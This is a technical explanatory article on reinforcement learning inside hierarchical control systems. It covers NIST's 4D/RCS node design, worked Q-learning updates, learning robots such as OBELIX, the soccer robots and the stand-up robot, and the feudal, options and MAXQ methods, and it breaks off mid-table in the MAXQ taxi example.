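# Reinforcement learning inside hierarchical control systems

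## What is a hierarchical control node, and what does it mean for it to learn?

A hierarchical control system divides the control of a machine, plant or fleet among many controllers arranged in a tree. The controller at the top receives the overall task, breaks it into smaller tasks and sends these as commands to the controllers below it. Those controllers do the same, down to the bottom level, where controllers send signals to motors, valves or brakes. Each controller also reports the progress of its task to the one above it.

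In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trying actions, receiving a number that scores the outcome, and shifting towards the actions that score well. Engineers can apply it to one, several, or all of the controllers in the tree.

A node, or controller, is one decision-making unit with its own inputs, commands and task. When one controller commands another, the one issuing commands is the upper layer, and the one carrying them out, on a shorter timescale, is the lower layer. Commands are often subgoals, which name a situation the lower layer should bring about, such as "be at the far door within ten seconds".

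### Inside one node

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, has developed a general design for such trees since the 1970s under the name Real-time Control System. Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002), in *4D/RCS*, adapted it to unmanned military vehicles. Their version is useful here because it uses one generic node at every level, from the controller of a single motor to the headquarters of a battalion, and defines what the node contains. There are four processes, which share a database:

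- Sensory processing takes signals from sensors and from the nodes below, filters and groups them, and detects objects and events.
- World modelling maintains the node's estimate of the state of its surroundings. It also predicts what the sensors should report next and simulates the results of possible plans.
- Value judgment computes the cost, risk and benefit of plans and situations, and it "generates reward and punishment".
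- Behaviour generation accepts the command from above, selects a plan and issues commands to the nodes below.

Suppose that a vehicle's node receives a command to reach a point on the map. Behaviour generation proposes several routes, world modelling simulates each one, and value judgment scores the results. Behaviour generation then passes the best route down as a series of subgoals. While the vehicle drives, sensory processing compares what the sensors report with what the world model predicted, and the differences correct the model. The node also corrects its own actions. In the simplest form that Albus and colleagues give, the control action is

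u = u_ff + G(x* − x_d)

where u_ff is the action that the plan calls for, x* is the state that the world model predicts, x_d is the state that the command asks for, and G is a matrix that sets how strongly the node reacts to the gap between them.

When an error occurs, the lowest node concerned tries to correct it first. If its control law cannot do so, the error passes to the node above, which may revise the plan or change the goal. A human operator can also intervene at any node.

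Commands and status reports pass only between a superior and its own subordinates, so the chain of command is a tree. Queries, replies and broadcasts are not limited in this way. *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, a conference paper by Albus, describes their exchange as a graph that could in principle connect every node to every other. A node may therefore have data about parts of the machine that it does not command, and a designer who adds learning has to decide which of those data the learner receives.

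All four processes could learn. Sensory processing could learn to recognise objects, or to tell firm ground from mud. World modelling could learn to predict how the vehicle responds to a command. Value judgment could learn how much a situation is worth in the long run, and behaviour generation could learn which command to issue in each situation. NIST later put some of this into practice on a small field robot. *Learning in a Hierarchical Control System*, by Albus, Bostelman and colleagues, places learning in sensory processing, world modelling and behaviour generation, and distributes value judgment among the other modules. Reinforcement learning in the strict sense concerns value judgment, which produces the score, and behaviour generation, which chooses the action, so a node whose only learning component is a camera classifier learns by other means.

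### How often each layer decides

Higher layers decide less often than lower ones, and their decisions cover longer spans. Albus's rule of thumb for the design is that each step up the tree increases range in space and time about tenfold and reduces resolution about tenfold. The table shows the larger 2002 report's figures for a notional battalion. The last column is calculated by division.

| Level | What it coordinates | Plans ahead | Replans every | Replans in one hour |
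|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | Single actuators | 50 ms | 5 ms | 720,000 |
| Primitive | Groups of actuators | 500 ms | 50 ms | 72,000 |
| Subsystem | One subsystem, such as driving | 5 s | 500 ms | 7,200 |
| Vehicle | One vehicle | 1 min | 5 s | 720 |
| Section | Several vehicles | 10 min | 1 min | 60 |
| Platoon | 10 or more vehicles | 1 h | 5 min | 12 |
| Company | 40 or more vehicles | 5 h | 25 min | 2 or 3 |
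| Battalion | 160 or more vehicles | 24 h | 2 h | 1 every two hours |

The tenfold rule holds well up to the section level, but above that the planning horizon grows only about five- or sixfold per level. Maps widen more slowly, from 500 m for the vehicle to 2 km, 10 km and 30 km for the three levels above it. Every node plans ahead for ten to twelve times its own replanning interval. Each node therefore makes plans with roughly the same number of steps, and no node has to handle both a wide scope and fine detail. Albus and colleagues give this as the reason for layering, because it limits each node's computing load.

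These are design figures, not measurements. Albus reports that the Army's experimental vehicles implemented planning and control more or less fully only at the three lowest levels, and the 2002 report presents the numbers in its battalion example as illustrative. For any other system, the machine's dynamics determine the right values.

The last column matters most for a learner. A servo controller that learns by trial and error gets 720,000 trials in an hour of driving, while a platoon controller gets twelve. Unless the upper layers can practise in simulation, the layers whose decisions have the widest consequences get the least experience.

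### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

A reinforcement learning problem has three signals. The state is the information the learner uses to choose, the action is what it chooses, and the reward is a single number that scores what happened. At each step, the learner receives the state, acts, and then receives a reward and a new state.

The rule by which it chooses an action in each state is its policy. Learning means changing the policy so that it collects more reward over the long run, which may require an action that costs something now and pays later. To add up rewards that arrive at different times, the usual method multiplies each one by a discount, a number γ between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

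return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps after the next one counts as 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3.

A value function estimates the return a learner can expect from a given state if it follows its policy from there on. Reward measures only how good the immediate outcome is. A robot halfway down a clear corridor has earned no reward yet, but its state has a high value because the delivery point is near. An action-value function, usually written Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. A learner with accurate Q values can take the action with the highest value without further planning.

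Everything outside the learner counts as its environment. For a node in the middle of a tree, that includes the motors, the ground and all the controllers below it. The upper layer's action is a command, which becomes part of the state the lower layer uses to choose its own action. Reward also counts as external to the learner, even where a process inside the same node computes it, because reward defines the task, and the task would not be fixed if the learner could change its own reward.

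### One Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is among the simplest methods for estimating Q. It starts from arbitrary values and corrects one of them after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The error, in brackets, is a fresh estimate of the return (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old one.

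Take a delivery robot whose upper layer picks routes and whose lower layer steers. The robot stands at a doorway, and the upper layer can command "cross the hall" or "take the side corridor". Its current estimate for crossing the hall is 4. It issues that command, the lower layer carries it out, and the upper layer receives a reward of −1 for the time spent. From the far side of the hall, the best available command has an estimated value of 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1:

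- fresh estimate: −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8
- error: 8 − 4 = 4
- new value: 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.4

If the same thing happens again, the error is 3.6 and the value rises to 4.76. After ten such crossings the value is about 6.6, and it keeps approaching 8. The learner uses only the record of what followed the command, without a map of the hall or a model of the lower layer.

The Q-learning update has the same form as a running average. *Model-Free Methods*, a textbook chapter, shows that the mean of m samples equals the previous mean plus 1/m times the difference between the newest sample and that previous mean. The Q-learning update replaces 1/m with a general learning rate. According to the chapter, for the estimate to settle, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. This means the rates must stay large enough to correct a bad starting value but shrink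 enough for the noise to die out. A constant rate such as 0.1 never shrinks, so the estimate keeps fluctuating with each new sample.

The learner must also keep trying actions that look worse. If the robot never takes the side corridor, it can't correct a wrong estimate of how good that route is. This exploration only takes time in a simulator, but on a real machine it can also cause damage.

### Supervised learning and adaptive control

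Supervised learning trains on examples that include the right answer. For instance, an engineer could record an expert driver and train a steering controller to reproduce the expert's steering angle in each situation. A reward contains much less information, because it scores only the action the learner took. If the robot brakes and receives a reward of −3, it has to try swerving to find out whether that would have scored better.

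Adaptive control is a closer relative, and much older in engineering practice. An adaptive controller adjusts its parameters while it runs, such as the matrix G in the control law above or the coefficients of a model that predicts how the vehicle responds. The engineer fixes the form of the controller and specifies the behaviour it should produce. The controller then adjusts its parameters based on the gap between the specified and measured behaviour. Reinforcement learning does not need a desired trajectory to measure against, and the consequences of an action may appear long after it.

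Adaptive control and reinforcement learning overlap. Albus and colleagues liken their field robot to "indirect" adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts a map of the process and then bases its decisions on that map. Some reinforcement learners also build a model of their environment and plan with it. The tension between probing the environment and making progress towards the goal, which Albus and colleagues call one of the most central ideas in adaptive control, is known in reinforcement learning as the exploration problem. Still, retuning a controller's gains to follow a given path is a narrower task than choosing the path, and a vendor who says a control system "learns" may mean either.

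### Credit over time and across layers

A success or failure follows a long series of decisions, and the learner must work out which of them mattered. Marvin Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem in 1961. Q-learning solves it by passing value backwards. When the robot delivers its parcel, the last command before delivery gains value first. On a later run, the command before that gains value because it leads to a state that now has a high value, and so on towards the start.

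A hierarchy also requires credit assignment across layers, which means working out which layer's decision caused the result. Suppose the robot crosses the hall and arrives late. The upper layer may have chosen badly, because the hall was full of people, or the lower layer may have steered badly through a hall that was easy to cross. The delay and the reward for the whole task are the same in both cases.

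Status reports help identify which layer caused a failure, but they don't settle it. If the lower layer reached every subgoal on time and the delivery still failed, the fault probably lies with the choice of subgoals. If it missed a subgoal, it may have performed poorly, or the subgoal may have been out of reach from the start. Many designs therefore give each controller a local reward for its own subtask, separate from the reward for the whole task. A local reward makes it clearer what the lower layer should learn, but someone has to make sure that earning it also helps with the overall task.

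### Stationarity, frozen layers and flat learners

The standard guarantees for Q-learning assume a stationary problem. The same action in the same state must always have the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities, and the rule that determines rewards must not change.

In the doorway example, the odds depend on how well the lower layer steers. If that layer is also learning, "cross the hall" may end in a collision this week and go smoothly next week. The upper layer's past experience then no longer reflects how the lower layer behaves. Non-stationarity is a change in the learning problem a controller faces, and here another controller's learning causes it. The upper layer can also cause it for the lower layer, because a change in the upper layer's policy changes the mix of commands the lower layer practises on.

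The learning rate affects how quickly the upper layer's estimate adjusts when the lower layer changes. Suppose the upper layer has averaged 100 crossings when the lower layer suddenly improves. If the upper layer weights all samples equally, the old ones still make up 100/120, or 83 per cent, of the estimate after 20 more crossings. With a constant rate of 0.1, their weight drops to 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The constant rate follows the change much better, but its estimate never quite settles.

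The simplest remedy is to freeze one of the layers after training, so that its policy no longer updates while the others learn. When the lower layer is frozen, the upper layer's commands have stable consequences again, provided that the environment is also stable. However, the frozen layer keeps its existing faults and cannot adapt to commands that were absent from its training.

A flat learner avoids the problem because it has no layers. It is a single policy that chooses the lowest-level actions directly, and researchers commonly use it as the baseline for judging a hierarchy. It has difficulty learning from distant rewards. At the servo interval of 5 ms, a reward one minute away is 12,000 decisions away, and a discount of 0.99 per decision leaves it with practically no weight. For a controller that decides every 5 seconds, the same reward is 12 decisions away and keeps 89 per cent of its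 weight. A designer can give the reward the same weight in the flat learner by raising the discount to 0.99999, but the learner must then assign credit for the reward across all 12,000 decisions.

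## How was learning first placed inside control hierarchies?

The flat learner's difficulty with distant rewards is worse on a physical robot, which can make only a limited number of trials. In 1991, Mahadevan and Connell at IBM called this problem especially acute for real robots, and they divided the controller into parts that could each learn something simpler. Other groups divided it differently, and learning takes place in different parts of the hierarchy in the four robots described here, which date from 1991 to 2006. Their tasks are small by present standards.

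### OBELIX and the subsumption architecture

OBELIX was a round robot, 30 cm across, that pushed empty cartons around a laboratory. Its controller followed the subsumption architecture, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced in 1986. A subsumption controller consists of behaviours, such as "keep following the wall", that each turn sensor readings into motor commands independently. When two behaviours issue commands at once, a fixed priority order determines which command reaches the motors. Engineers can extend the robot by adding a behaviour on top of the existing ones. The hierarchy sets only precedence, because behaviours do not send each other subgoals or reports.

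Programming the behaviours by hand was laborious, so Mahadevan and Connell had the robot learn them. They divided box pushing into three behaviours, wrote a reward for each, and fixed their priorities and the conditions under which each could take control. The robot learned only which actions to take within each behaviour.

| Behaviour, highest priority first | When it applies | Reward |
|---|---|---|
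| Get unwedged | While the robot is stalled, and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 for moving forward again, −3 for staying stalled |
| Push a box | While the robot is pushing, and for 5 steps after it loses contact | +1 for moving forward in contact, −3 for losing contact |
| Find a box | Always | +3 for a forward move that ends with an object close ahead, −1 for one that does not, 0 otherwise |

Without the five extra steps, the pushing behaviour would lose control as soon as the box slipped away, and the robot would never learn how to regain contact. The steps also serve as a short memory. The same sonar reading may call for a different action if the robot was pushing a box a moment ago, and the condition for taking control keeps track of that. Mahadevan and Connell (1991), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture*, present this memory and the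 more frequent rewards as the architecture's two advantages for a learner.

The sensors supplied 18 bits of information, giving about 262,000 possible states. In each state the robot could move forward, or turn left or right by 22 or 45 degrees. A learning run lasted 2,000 steps, so the robot could visit less than 1 per cent of the states, and plain Q-learning would have taught it nothing about the rest.

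Mahadevan and Connell therefore applied each update to similar states as well. One of their two methods merged some neighbouring sonar bits and then added up the differences between two states, with a weight of 5 for the contact and stall bits, 2 for close sonar readings and 1 for the others. States that differed by 2 or less shared the update. Two states could therefore differ in one close sonar reading and still share updates, but a state in which the robot was touching an object never shared them with a state in which it was not. The other method grouped states into statistical clusters.

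All three behaviours learned during the same run, each during the steps when it had control. With clustering, the box finder ended with an average reward of 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 3, well above what random actions earned but below what a program Mahadevan and Connell wrote by hand earned. Random actions did well only at getting unwedged, because a stuck robot that moves at random soon comes free.

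To compare the three behaviours with a single learner, Mahadevan and Connell built a controller with one module that was always active. It received a reward of 1 whenever it pushed a box and 0 otherwise. With clustering, the single learner pushed a box for 35 of the 2,000 steps, and the three behaviours together pushed one for 72. With the other method, the counts were 27 and 65.

The divided controller pushed boxes at least twice as much, but 72 steps is still under 4 per cent of the run. Mahadevan and Connell attribute the low counts partly to the difficulty of detecting boxes by sonar. The comparison also does not show why the divided controller did better. Its three behaviours received extra rewards, such as for approaching an object, and started with hand-written rules about when to push and when to back out. Mahadevan and Connell did not test a single learner with the same extra rewards,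 which might have narrowed the gap.

A year earlier, Pattie Maes and Rodney Brooks had done the reverse by fixing a robot's behaviours and having it learn to coordinate them. Mahadevan and Connell listed learning both the behaviours and their coordination at once as future work.

### Values from below as the state above

Work on soccer robots in Japan went further in this direction. *Multi-Layered Learning System for Real Robot Behavior Acquisition*, a 2005 chapter by Takahashi and Asada, describes several versions of a hierarchy in which every layer learns. The hierarchy consists of many small modules of the same kind. Each module uses Q-learning to learn how to reach one particular situation, which is its goal.

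Two layers connect as follows:

1. A lower module receives a reward of 1 when it reaches its goal. Because of the discount, the value of a state then measures how close the robot is to the goal.
2. The module scales this value so that it equals 1 at the goal, and passes the result upwards. With a discount of 0.9, a module five steps from its goal would report about 0.59, and a module 20 steps away about 0.12.
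3. The upper module takes the pattern of these numbers as its state. It receives no camera images or wheel speeds.
4. The upper module's action is to activate a lower module, which then follows its own policy towards its own goal. It does so by activating modules in the layer below it or, at the bottom, by setting the motors.
5. As the robot moves, the lower modules report new numbers. The upper module uses these to update its estimate of how good the activation was.

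A designer can repeat the construction to add more layers. The upper module can distinguish only situations that the modules below it distinguish. If two places are equally close to every lower goal, they are the same state for the upper module, even if one has an obstacle in the way. The upper state also depends on what the lower modules have learned so far, so if they kept learning, their outputs could change while the robot stood still.

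Takahashi and Asada first tried this on a wheeled robot that had to drive to a position just in front of a soccer goal. The robot had two cameras, one with a wide-angle lens and one with a mirror that gave an all-round view. At the bottom layer, the state was the goal's position in the camera images. Each image had a 9 by 9 grid, which gives 162 states for the two cameras. Each of the two wheels had three possible torques, which gives nine actions.

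The robot moved at random for about two hours. The system used this experience to build four layers, with 40 modules at the bottom, 15 in the second, 4 in the third and 1 at the top. It chose the bottom modules' goals itself by spreading them evenly over the state space. Random movement is enough for Q-learning because the update uses the best available next action, whichever action the robot takes next. Random movement also kept the layers from interfering with each other's training, since no upper module issued commands while the robot gathered experience.

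After the learning stage, the robot started far from the goal, facing away from it, and the top module directed it to the target through the layers below. Takahashi and Asada show one run in a diagram but report no success rate or comparison with a flat learner. A flat learner would have been a strong baseline here, because with 162 states and nine actions it would have had only 1,458 values to estimate.

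The stronger arguments for the design concern larger tasks and reuse. Takahashi and Asada (2000), in *Behavior Acquisition by Multi-Layered Reinforcement Learning*, argue that small modules let a robot apply what it has learned to related tasks. In a 2001 version, separate groups of bottom modules handled the ball and the goal, and separate groups handled each camera. The upper layer combined the outputs of groups that handled different objects into a joint state. When two groups handled the same object through different cameras, one could fill in if the other no longer detected it.

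A later robot had a kicking device as well as wheels. This time, the designers chose the subtasks. Some modules learned to move the vehicle, for example to chase the ball or reach the goal, and others learned to catch the ball, kick it or return the kicker to its resting position. Once these modules had learned, Takahashi and Asada added upper modules that learned to combine them. The robot learned to place the ball in the centre circle and to shoot at the goal.

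A 2003 version took its subtasks from a human coach, who demonstrated three tasks in order of difficulty: chasing a ball, shooting it into the goal, and shooting with an obstacle in the way. The system found the parts of each demonstration that its existing modules did not account for and created a new module for each part. It based each module's goal on where the corresponding part ended, and selected the few sensor variables that best described that goal. The robot could therefore keep its ball-chasing module when it learned to shoot.

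Takahashi and Asada acknowledge that spreading modules evenly was inefficient, that the coaching method relied on many rules of thumb, and that designers still often had to set each module's goal by hand. They also note that modules at the same level could interfere with each other. For example, the kicker's catching behaviour succeeds only if the vehicle stands still, but the catching module doesn't control the wheels.

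### A robot that learned to stand up

In Takahashi and Asada's design, the upper layer selects from skills that already exist in the layer below. In Morimoto and Doya's *Acquisition of stand-up behavior by a real robot using hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2001), the upper layer instead sets a target posture, and the lower layer learns to reach it.

Their robot had three rigid links, with motors at a hip and a knee. It was 70 cm long and weighed just under 5 kg. Its task was to get up from the floor. It was not fixed to the ground, and its shape prevented it from rising slowly while staying balanced, so it had to swing its body and use the momentum.

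The upper layer worked with three angles: the hip, the knee, and the tilt of the line from the robot's centre of mass to its foot. It ignored speeds and divided the angles into coarse steps of 50, 25 and 30 degrees, which gives 32 postures if the grid includes both ends of each range. Each action selected a nearby posture as the next subgoal, and the layer learned which to select through a form of Q-learning that spreads each update back over earlier decisions.

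The lower layer received the actual angles and their speeds, six numbers in all, and set the torque at the two joints. A simple fixed controller pulled the joints towards the subgoal, and the learned part added a correction. Each subgoal had its own lower learner, and control passed to the next learner when the robot came within 10 degrees of the subgoal posture.

Morimoto and Doya set the rewards for both layers. The upper layer earned 1 when the robot stood up and stayed up. It also earned a supplementary reward for each subgoal that the lower layer reached:

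R_sub = 0.25 (Y/L + 1)

where Y is the height of the robot's head and L is the robot's total length. A subgoal with the head at half the robot's length was therefore worth 0.375. Reaching the final upright posture was worth 1, whether or not the robot then fell over. The lower layer's reward depended on its distance d, in degrees, from the subgoal it had received:

r = exp(−d²/30²) − 1

The lower layer's reward was 0 at the subgoal, about −0.63 at a distance of 30 degrees, and close to −1 far away. The idea of rewarding a lower controller for carrying out its superior's command comes from feudal learning. The lower layer received a penalty of 1.5 for a fall. Once the robot had stood up for the first time, the lower layer also received a bonus for reaching each subgoal with joint speeds close to those of earlier successes. This bonus was useful because the upper layer could not tell apart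 two identical postures that might have completely different momentum, and the robot could not stand up without the right momentum.

Both layers learned at the same time. Early in training, the robot got through only a few subgoals per trial because the lower layer could not yet reach them. After about 300 trials, the first two subgoals were suitable and the lower layer could reach them. Over the next 300 trials, Morimoto and Doya gradually reduced the random variation in the lower layer's torques, except for the final subgoal, where it was small from the start.

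A simulation run ended when the robot had stood up ten times, or after 1,000 trials. Seven of the ten runs succeeded, after an average of 749 trials, or 30 minutes of simulated time. The successful runs used an average of 4.3 subgoals. Morimoto and Doya then transferred the controllers from those seven runs to the real robot, where both layers continued to learn. Six of the seven succeeded within the 200-trial limit, after an average of 164 trials. The paper's abstract rounds the two trial averages to 750 and 170.

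The comparison with a flat learner used a simpler simulated robot, with the knee held straight. The table shows the results for different sizes of the upper layer's hip step.

| Controller | Hip step | Successful runs | Average trials in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 25° | 90% | 408 |
| Two layers | 30° | 100% | 375 |
| Two layers | 50° | 20% | 463 |
| Flat learner | none | 50% | 1,685 |

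The flat learner failed with a simple reward for the height of the head. To help it, Morimoto and Doya wrote a more elaborate reward, narrowed the range of the joint, and allowed 2,000 trials instead of 1,000. The hierarchy still needed only about a quarter as many trials with hip steps of 25 or 30 degrees, but with 50-degree steps it succeeded less often than the flat learner. The coarser grid skipped the most sharply curved point of the movement, which left the lower layer with a difficult stretch that it often failed to learn. The hierarchy's advantage therefore depended on the designer choosing a suitable grid.

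Learning also depended on the supplementary reward. In ten runs without it, the robot never learned to stand up within 1,000 trials. Morimoto and Doya explain that the upper layer otherwise receives no reward early on, so its learning does not favour subgoals that the lower layer can reach. Their test also held the random variation in the lower layer constant, but that change alone is unlikely to explain why the success rate fell from 90 or 100 per cent to zero.

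### The LAGR robot

NIST's field robot had a more complete control hierarchy than any of these, and used the least reinforcement learning. DARPA, the US military's research agency, supplied identical small vehicles to the teams in its Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) programme. The vehicles had to find their way across rough terrain to a given point. Albus and colleagues at NIST controlled theirs with two levels of the 4D/RCS design, which was enough for courses about 100 m on a side and missions of under four minutes.

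The upper level planned a route on a map 120 m across, with 60 cm cells, and sent the lower level a list of waypoints. The lower level used a map 40 m across, with 20 cm cells, to choose a short path around obstacles. Each part of the system reported its status to a supervising program on every cycle. Lower-level processing also sent up labelled points from the camera images, and the upper level used them to build learned terrain models, which it sent back down for use on new images.

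The system learned by example, building models of terrain from what its cameras saw. Two pairs of cameras measured the height of nearby surfaces, and the software labelled each point as ground or obstacle. The system recorded the colours and textures of the points in each map cell. If a cell had enough points and at least 95 per cent shared a label, the system used the cell to create a new terrain model or merged it with a similar one. The traversal cost of each terrain model was the share of its points labelled as obstacles. The robot could then use appearance alone to estimate the cost of terrain too far away for the cameras to measure its height.

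This is supervised learning, with the height measurements as labels. The robot corrected these labels through experience. Tall grass, for instance, looks like an obstacle on camera, but the vehicle can drive through it. The system rated a cell and similar-looking terrain as easier to cross after the vehicle crossed that cell, and as harder after the bumper hit something there.

The robot also kept the upper level's map between runs. The map's large cells made small position errors less harmful when the robot combined old and new data. After a successful run, the robot also saved the path, with loops and detours removed, to guide the planner on the next run.

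Most of this falls outside reinforcement learning because no policy changed to collect more reward. The engineers wrote the rules for choosing a route, and a standard search method called A* used them to find the best route on the current map. Learning changed the map, which in turn changed the route. The system used bumper hits, which resemble negative rewards, only to correct its estimate for that kind of terrain. It did not trace a collision back to the decisions that had led to it. Saving a successful path comes closer to learning from reward, but the robot did not estimate how good the alternatives were. Albus and colleagues compare their robot to an animal that repeats actions that brought it nearer to a goal, which describes the robot's behaviour better than its algorithm.

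A government team tested the software each month on its own vehicle. According to NIST's *DARPA Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) Project (Concluded)*, there were 27 tests in three years, and NIST took part in 21 of them, outside the competition. However, the NIST tests listed on the page add up to 22. NIST ran its own system in the first 14. In the later tests, it ran controllers that combined the best algorithms from several teams, so those tests did not evaluate NIST's learning methods alone.

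NIST gives no scores on that page, and the 2006 manuscript by Albus and colleagues contains only images and maps from the test logs. One pair of maps shows the planned path with and without information from an earlier run, and the team judges that the saved map clearly helped. They published results from the test series a year later in *Integrating Learning Into a Hierarchical Vehicle Control System* (Albus, Bostelman and colleagues, 2007), which also evaluates one of the learning algorithms.

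### Failures and safety

The experiments with OBELIX and the stand-up robot measured how fast a robot learned, not how reliable it was afterwards. OBELIX's pushing counts include its early mistakes. The stand-up runs ended at the tenth success, so they do not show how often the trained robot would have stood up in later attempts. Learning on hardware also involved many failures, which a 5 kg robot can survive but a car could not. If the average run of 164 trials contained ten successes, about 154 trials ended in a fall or ran out of time.

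The engineers had built some protection into the robots. The stand-up robot's controller capped each joint's torque at 24 newton metres whatever the lower layer learned, which limited the force of a movement but did not prevent a fall. OBELIX's unwedging behaviour took over only once the robot was stuck. The LAGR vehicle backed away after its bumper hit something. Its processors ran so close to their limits that it sometimes had to slow down for obstacle data to reach the planner in time.

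None of the four projects offered a safety guarantee, meaning a proof that the robot would stay out of dangerous situations during and after learning.

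## What should each controller be rewarded for?

A designer can reward a lower controller for carrying out its commands, for the success of the whole task, or for both. Morimoto and Doya's stand-up robot combined the two. Its lower layer received a reward for approaching the commanded posture and a penalty for falling, which ruins the whole task whatever the command was. Three methods published between 1992 and 2000 (feudal learning, options and MAXQ) show the results of each choice.

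### Rewarding obedience

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) took the first kind of reward to its extreme. They modelled their hierarchy on a feudal estate, in which each manager has complete power over the sub-manager below. In this report's terms, a manager is an upper controller that commands the lower one and decides its reward. The hierarchy follows two rules.

Under the first rule, reward hiding, the lower controller earns reward for carrying out its command, whether or not this helps with the upper controller's own task. It earns nothing if it misses its subgoal, even if it happens to complete the upper controller's task. A delivery robot's steering controller could therefore learn to cross a hall well during a week in which no parcel arrives. Dayan and Hinton wanted this effect because it lets the lower levels become competent before the system has reached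 its overall goal.

The second rule, information hiding, limits what each controller receives. A lower controller receives its own command but not the command that its superior is working on. An upper controller receives no record of the choices made below it, and it represents the state only in as much detail as its own commands require. It must still be told when a command has been completed and the approximate cost of carrying it out.

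The commands have no built-in meaning. At first, "south" is just an extra symbol in the lower controller's state. Because the reward depends on that symbol, the controller gradually learns different actions for different commands.

Dayan and Hinton tested the method in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters, and so on, with a controller for each area. A controller could command a move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring area, or a search for the goal within the current one. The top controller could only command a search, and the bottom controllers could only move. When a move crossed the border between two areas, the controller at that level updated its Q value only if all the levels below had carried out their commands. This kept it from crediting its command for a crossing that happened by accident.

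The feudal system was slower than flat Q-learning at first, wasting many moves because the lower levels could not yet carry out their commands and the upper levels had to learn which commands were impossible. It then learned the way to the goal much faster than the flat learner. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the system was slow to stop searching the old place, but it then explored efficiently because its lower controllers could already travel between areas. In mazes of different sizes, the advantage tended to appear after fewer iterations as the task became more complex.

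Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to tune either learner, so the size of the gap means little. The maze also suits the method, because its areas divide naturally. Even so, the division caused some errors, such as at one square where the system went north although the route south was better.

Obedience training also has drawbacks. Each lower controller has to learn every command it might receive, including useless ones, so the method is more attractive for machines whose tasks change. A more serious problem is that the upper controller's coarse map may leave out details that determine what happens next. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that this can make the upper controller's task impossible to solve.

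The simplest obedience reward is 1 for reaching the commanded state and 0 otherwise. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, describe feudal learning this way, although they train their own lower layer by imitation.

### Commands that last several steps

An upper controller can learn from the result of a command only if it is clear when the command starts and ends. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced a general format for such commands, which they call options. An option has three parts:

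- a start condition, which is the set of states in which the upper controller may choose the option
- a policy, which selects the actions while the option runs
- a stopping condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

For example, a robot's docking option might be available whenever the battery charger is in sight. Its policy would steer towards the charger, and the option would end once the robot had docked or lost sight of the charger. A single action also counts as an option that always ends after one step. The upper controller can therefore use the same learning method to choose between single actions and long manoeuvres.

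The Q-learning update needs one change, because options last for different lengths of time. If option o starts in state s and ends k steps later in state s′, the update is:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

The maximum now runs over options, and r covers the whole run of the option, with the usual discount for each step:

r = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ

For example, suppose that the delivery robot receives a reward of −1 for each step it takes across the hall, the best option on the far side has a value of 10, and γ is 0.9. If the crossing takes three steps, r is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and the fresh estimate is −2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58. If poor steering stretches the crossing to five steps, the fresh estimate drops to 1.81. The upper layer's value for "cross the hall" therefore depends on how well the lower layer steers.

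If the options are fixed, the upper controller's problem is a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions take varying amounts of time. Under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning, the updated rule then converges to the best policy that can be built from those options.

That policy may still be poor. Sutton and colleagues tested options in a simulated grid of four rooms, with eight options that each led from a room to one of its two hallways. Learners with these options reached the goal much sooner than a learner with only single actions, even on the first attempt. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, a learner with only the hallway options did worse in the long run, because none of its options ended there. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, give the example of a robot with a fixed skill for opening doors. If a door sticks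 and needs an unusual push and jiggle, the skill may fail where a more flexible low-level policy could succeed. Adding single actions to the set of options restores access to the best policy, but having more choices can slow learning.

The definition of an option does not specify how its policy should learn, so Sutton and colleagues assign a subgoal value to each state in which the option may end. The learner maximises the ordinary task reward it collects along the way plus the subgoal value at the end. To train a hallway option, they gave the target hallway a value of 1 and all other states outside the room a value of 0. All ordinary rewards were zero in that experiment, so the option learned only from the subgoal values. On a real machine, the ordinary reward might include a penalty for energy use or collisions, which the option's policy would have to balance against reaching the hallway.

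### Splitting the value of a subtask

In a hierarchy with several levels, an upper controller needs to estimate both the reward from carrying out a command and the reward from the work that will remain afterwards. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) separates these estimates, which feudal learning does not. In its method, the designer divides the task into subtasks and specifies when each one ends, which actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and a local reward, called a pseudo-reward, for each state in which it can end. The learner then finds a policy for each subtask.

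The value of a choice splits into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the current subtask, s is the state, and a is the child that the subtask activates, which can be a smaller subtask or a single action. V(a, s) is the expected reward the child collects while it runs. C(i, s, a), the completion value, is the expected reward that subtask i collects after the child ends and before i itself ends, discounted back to the start of the child. If the child is a subtask, its V equals the Q value of the child it activates in turn, and that Q value splits in the same way. If the child is a single action, V is the expected immediate reward.

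Dietterich explains this with a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. A passenger waits at one of four marked locations and wants to go to one of the four. The reward is −1 for each action, with an additional +20 for a delivery and an additional −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or put down the passenger. The whole task, called Root, uses the subtasks Get and Put, which both use Navigate to drive to a given location.

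Suppose that the taxi is one square south of the passenger, who is at the red location and wants to go to the blue one. With no discount, the values are:

| Subtask i | Chosen child a | V(a, s) | C(i, s, a) | Q(i, s, a) |
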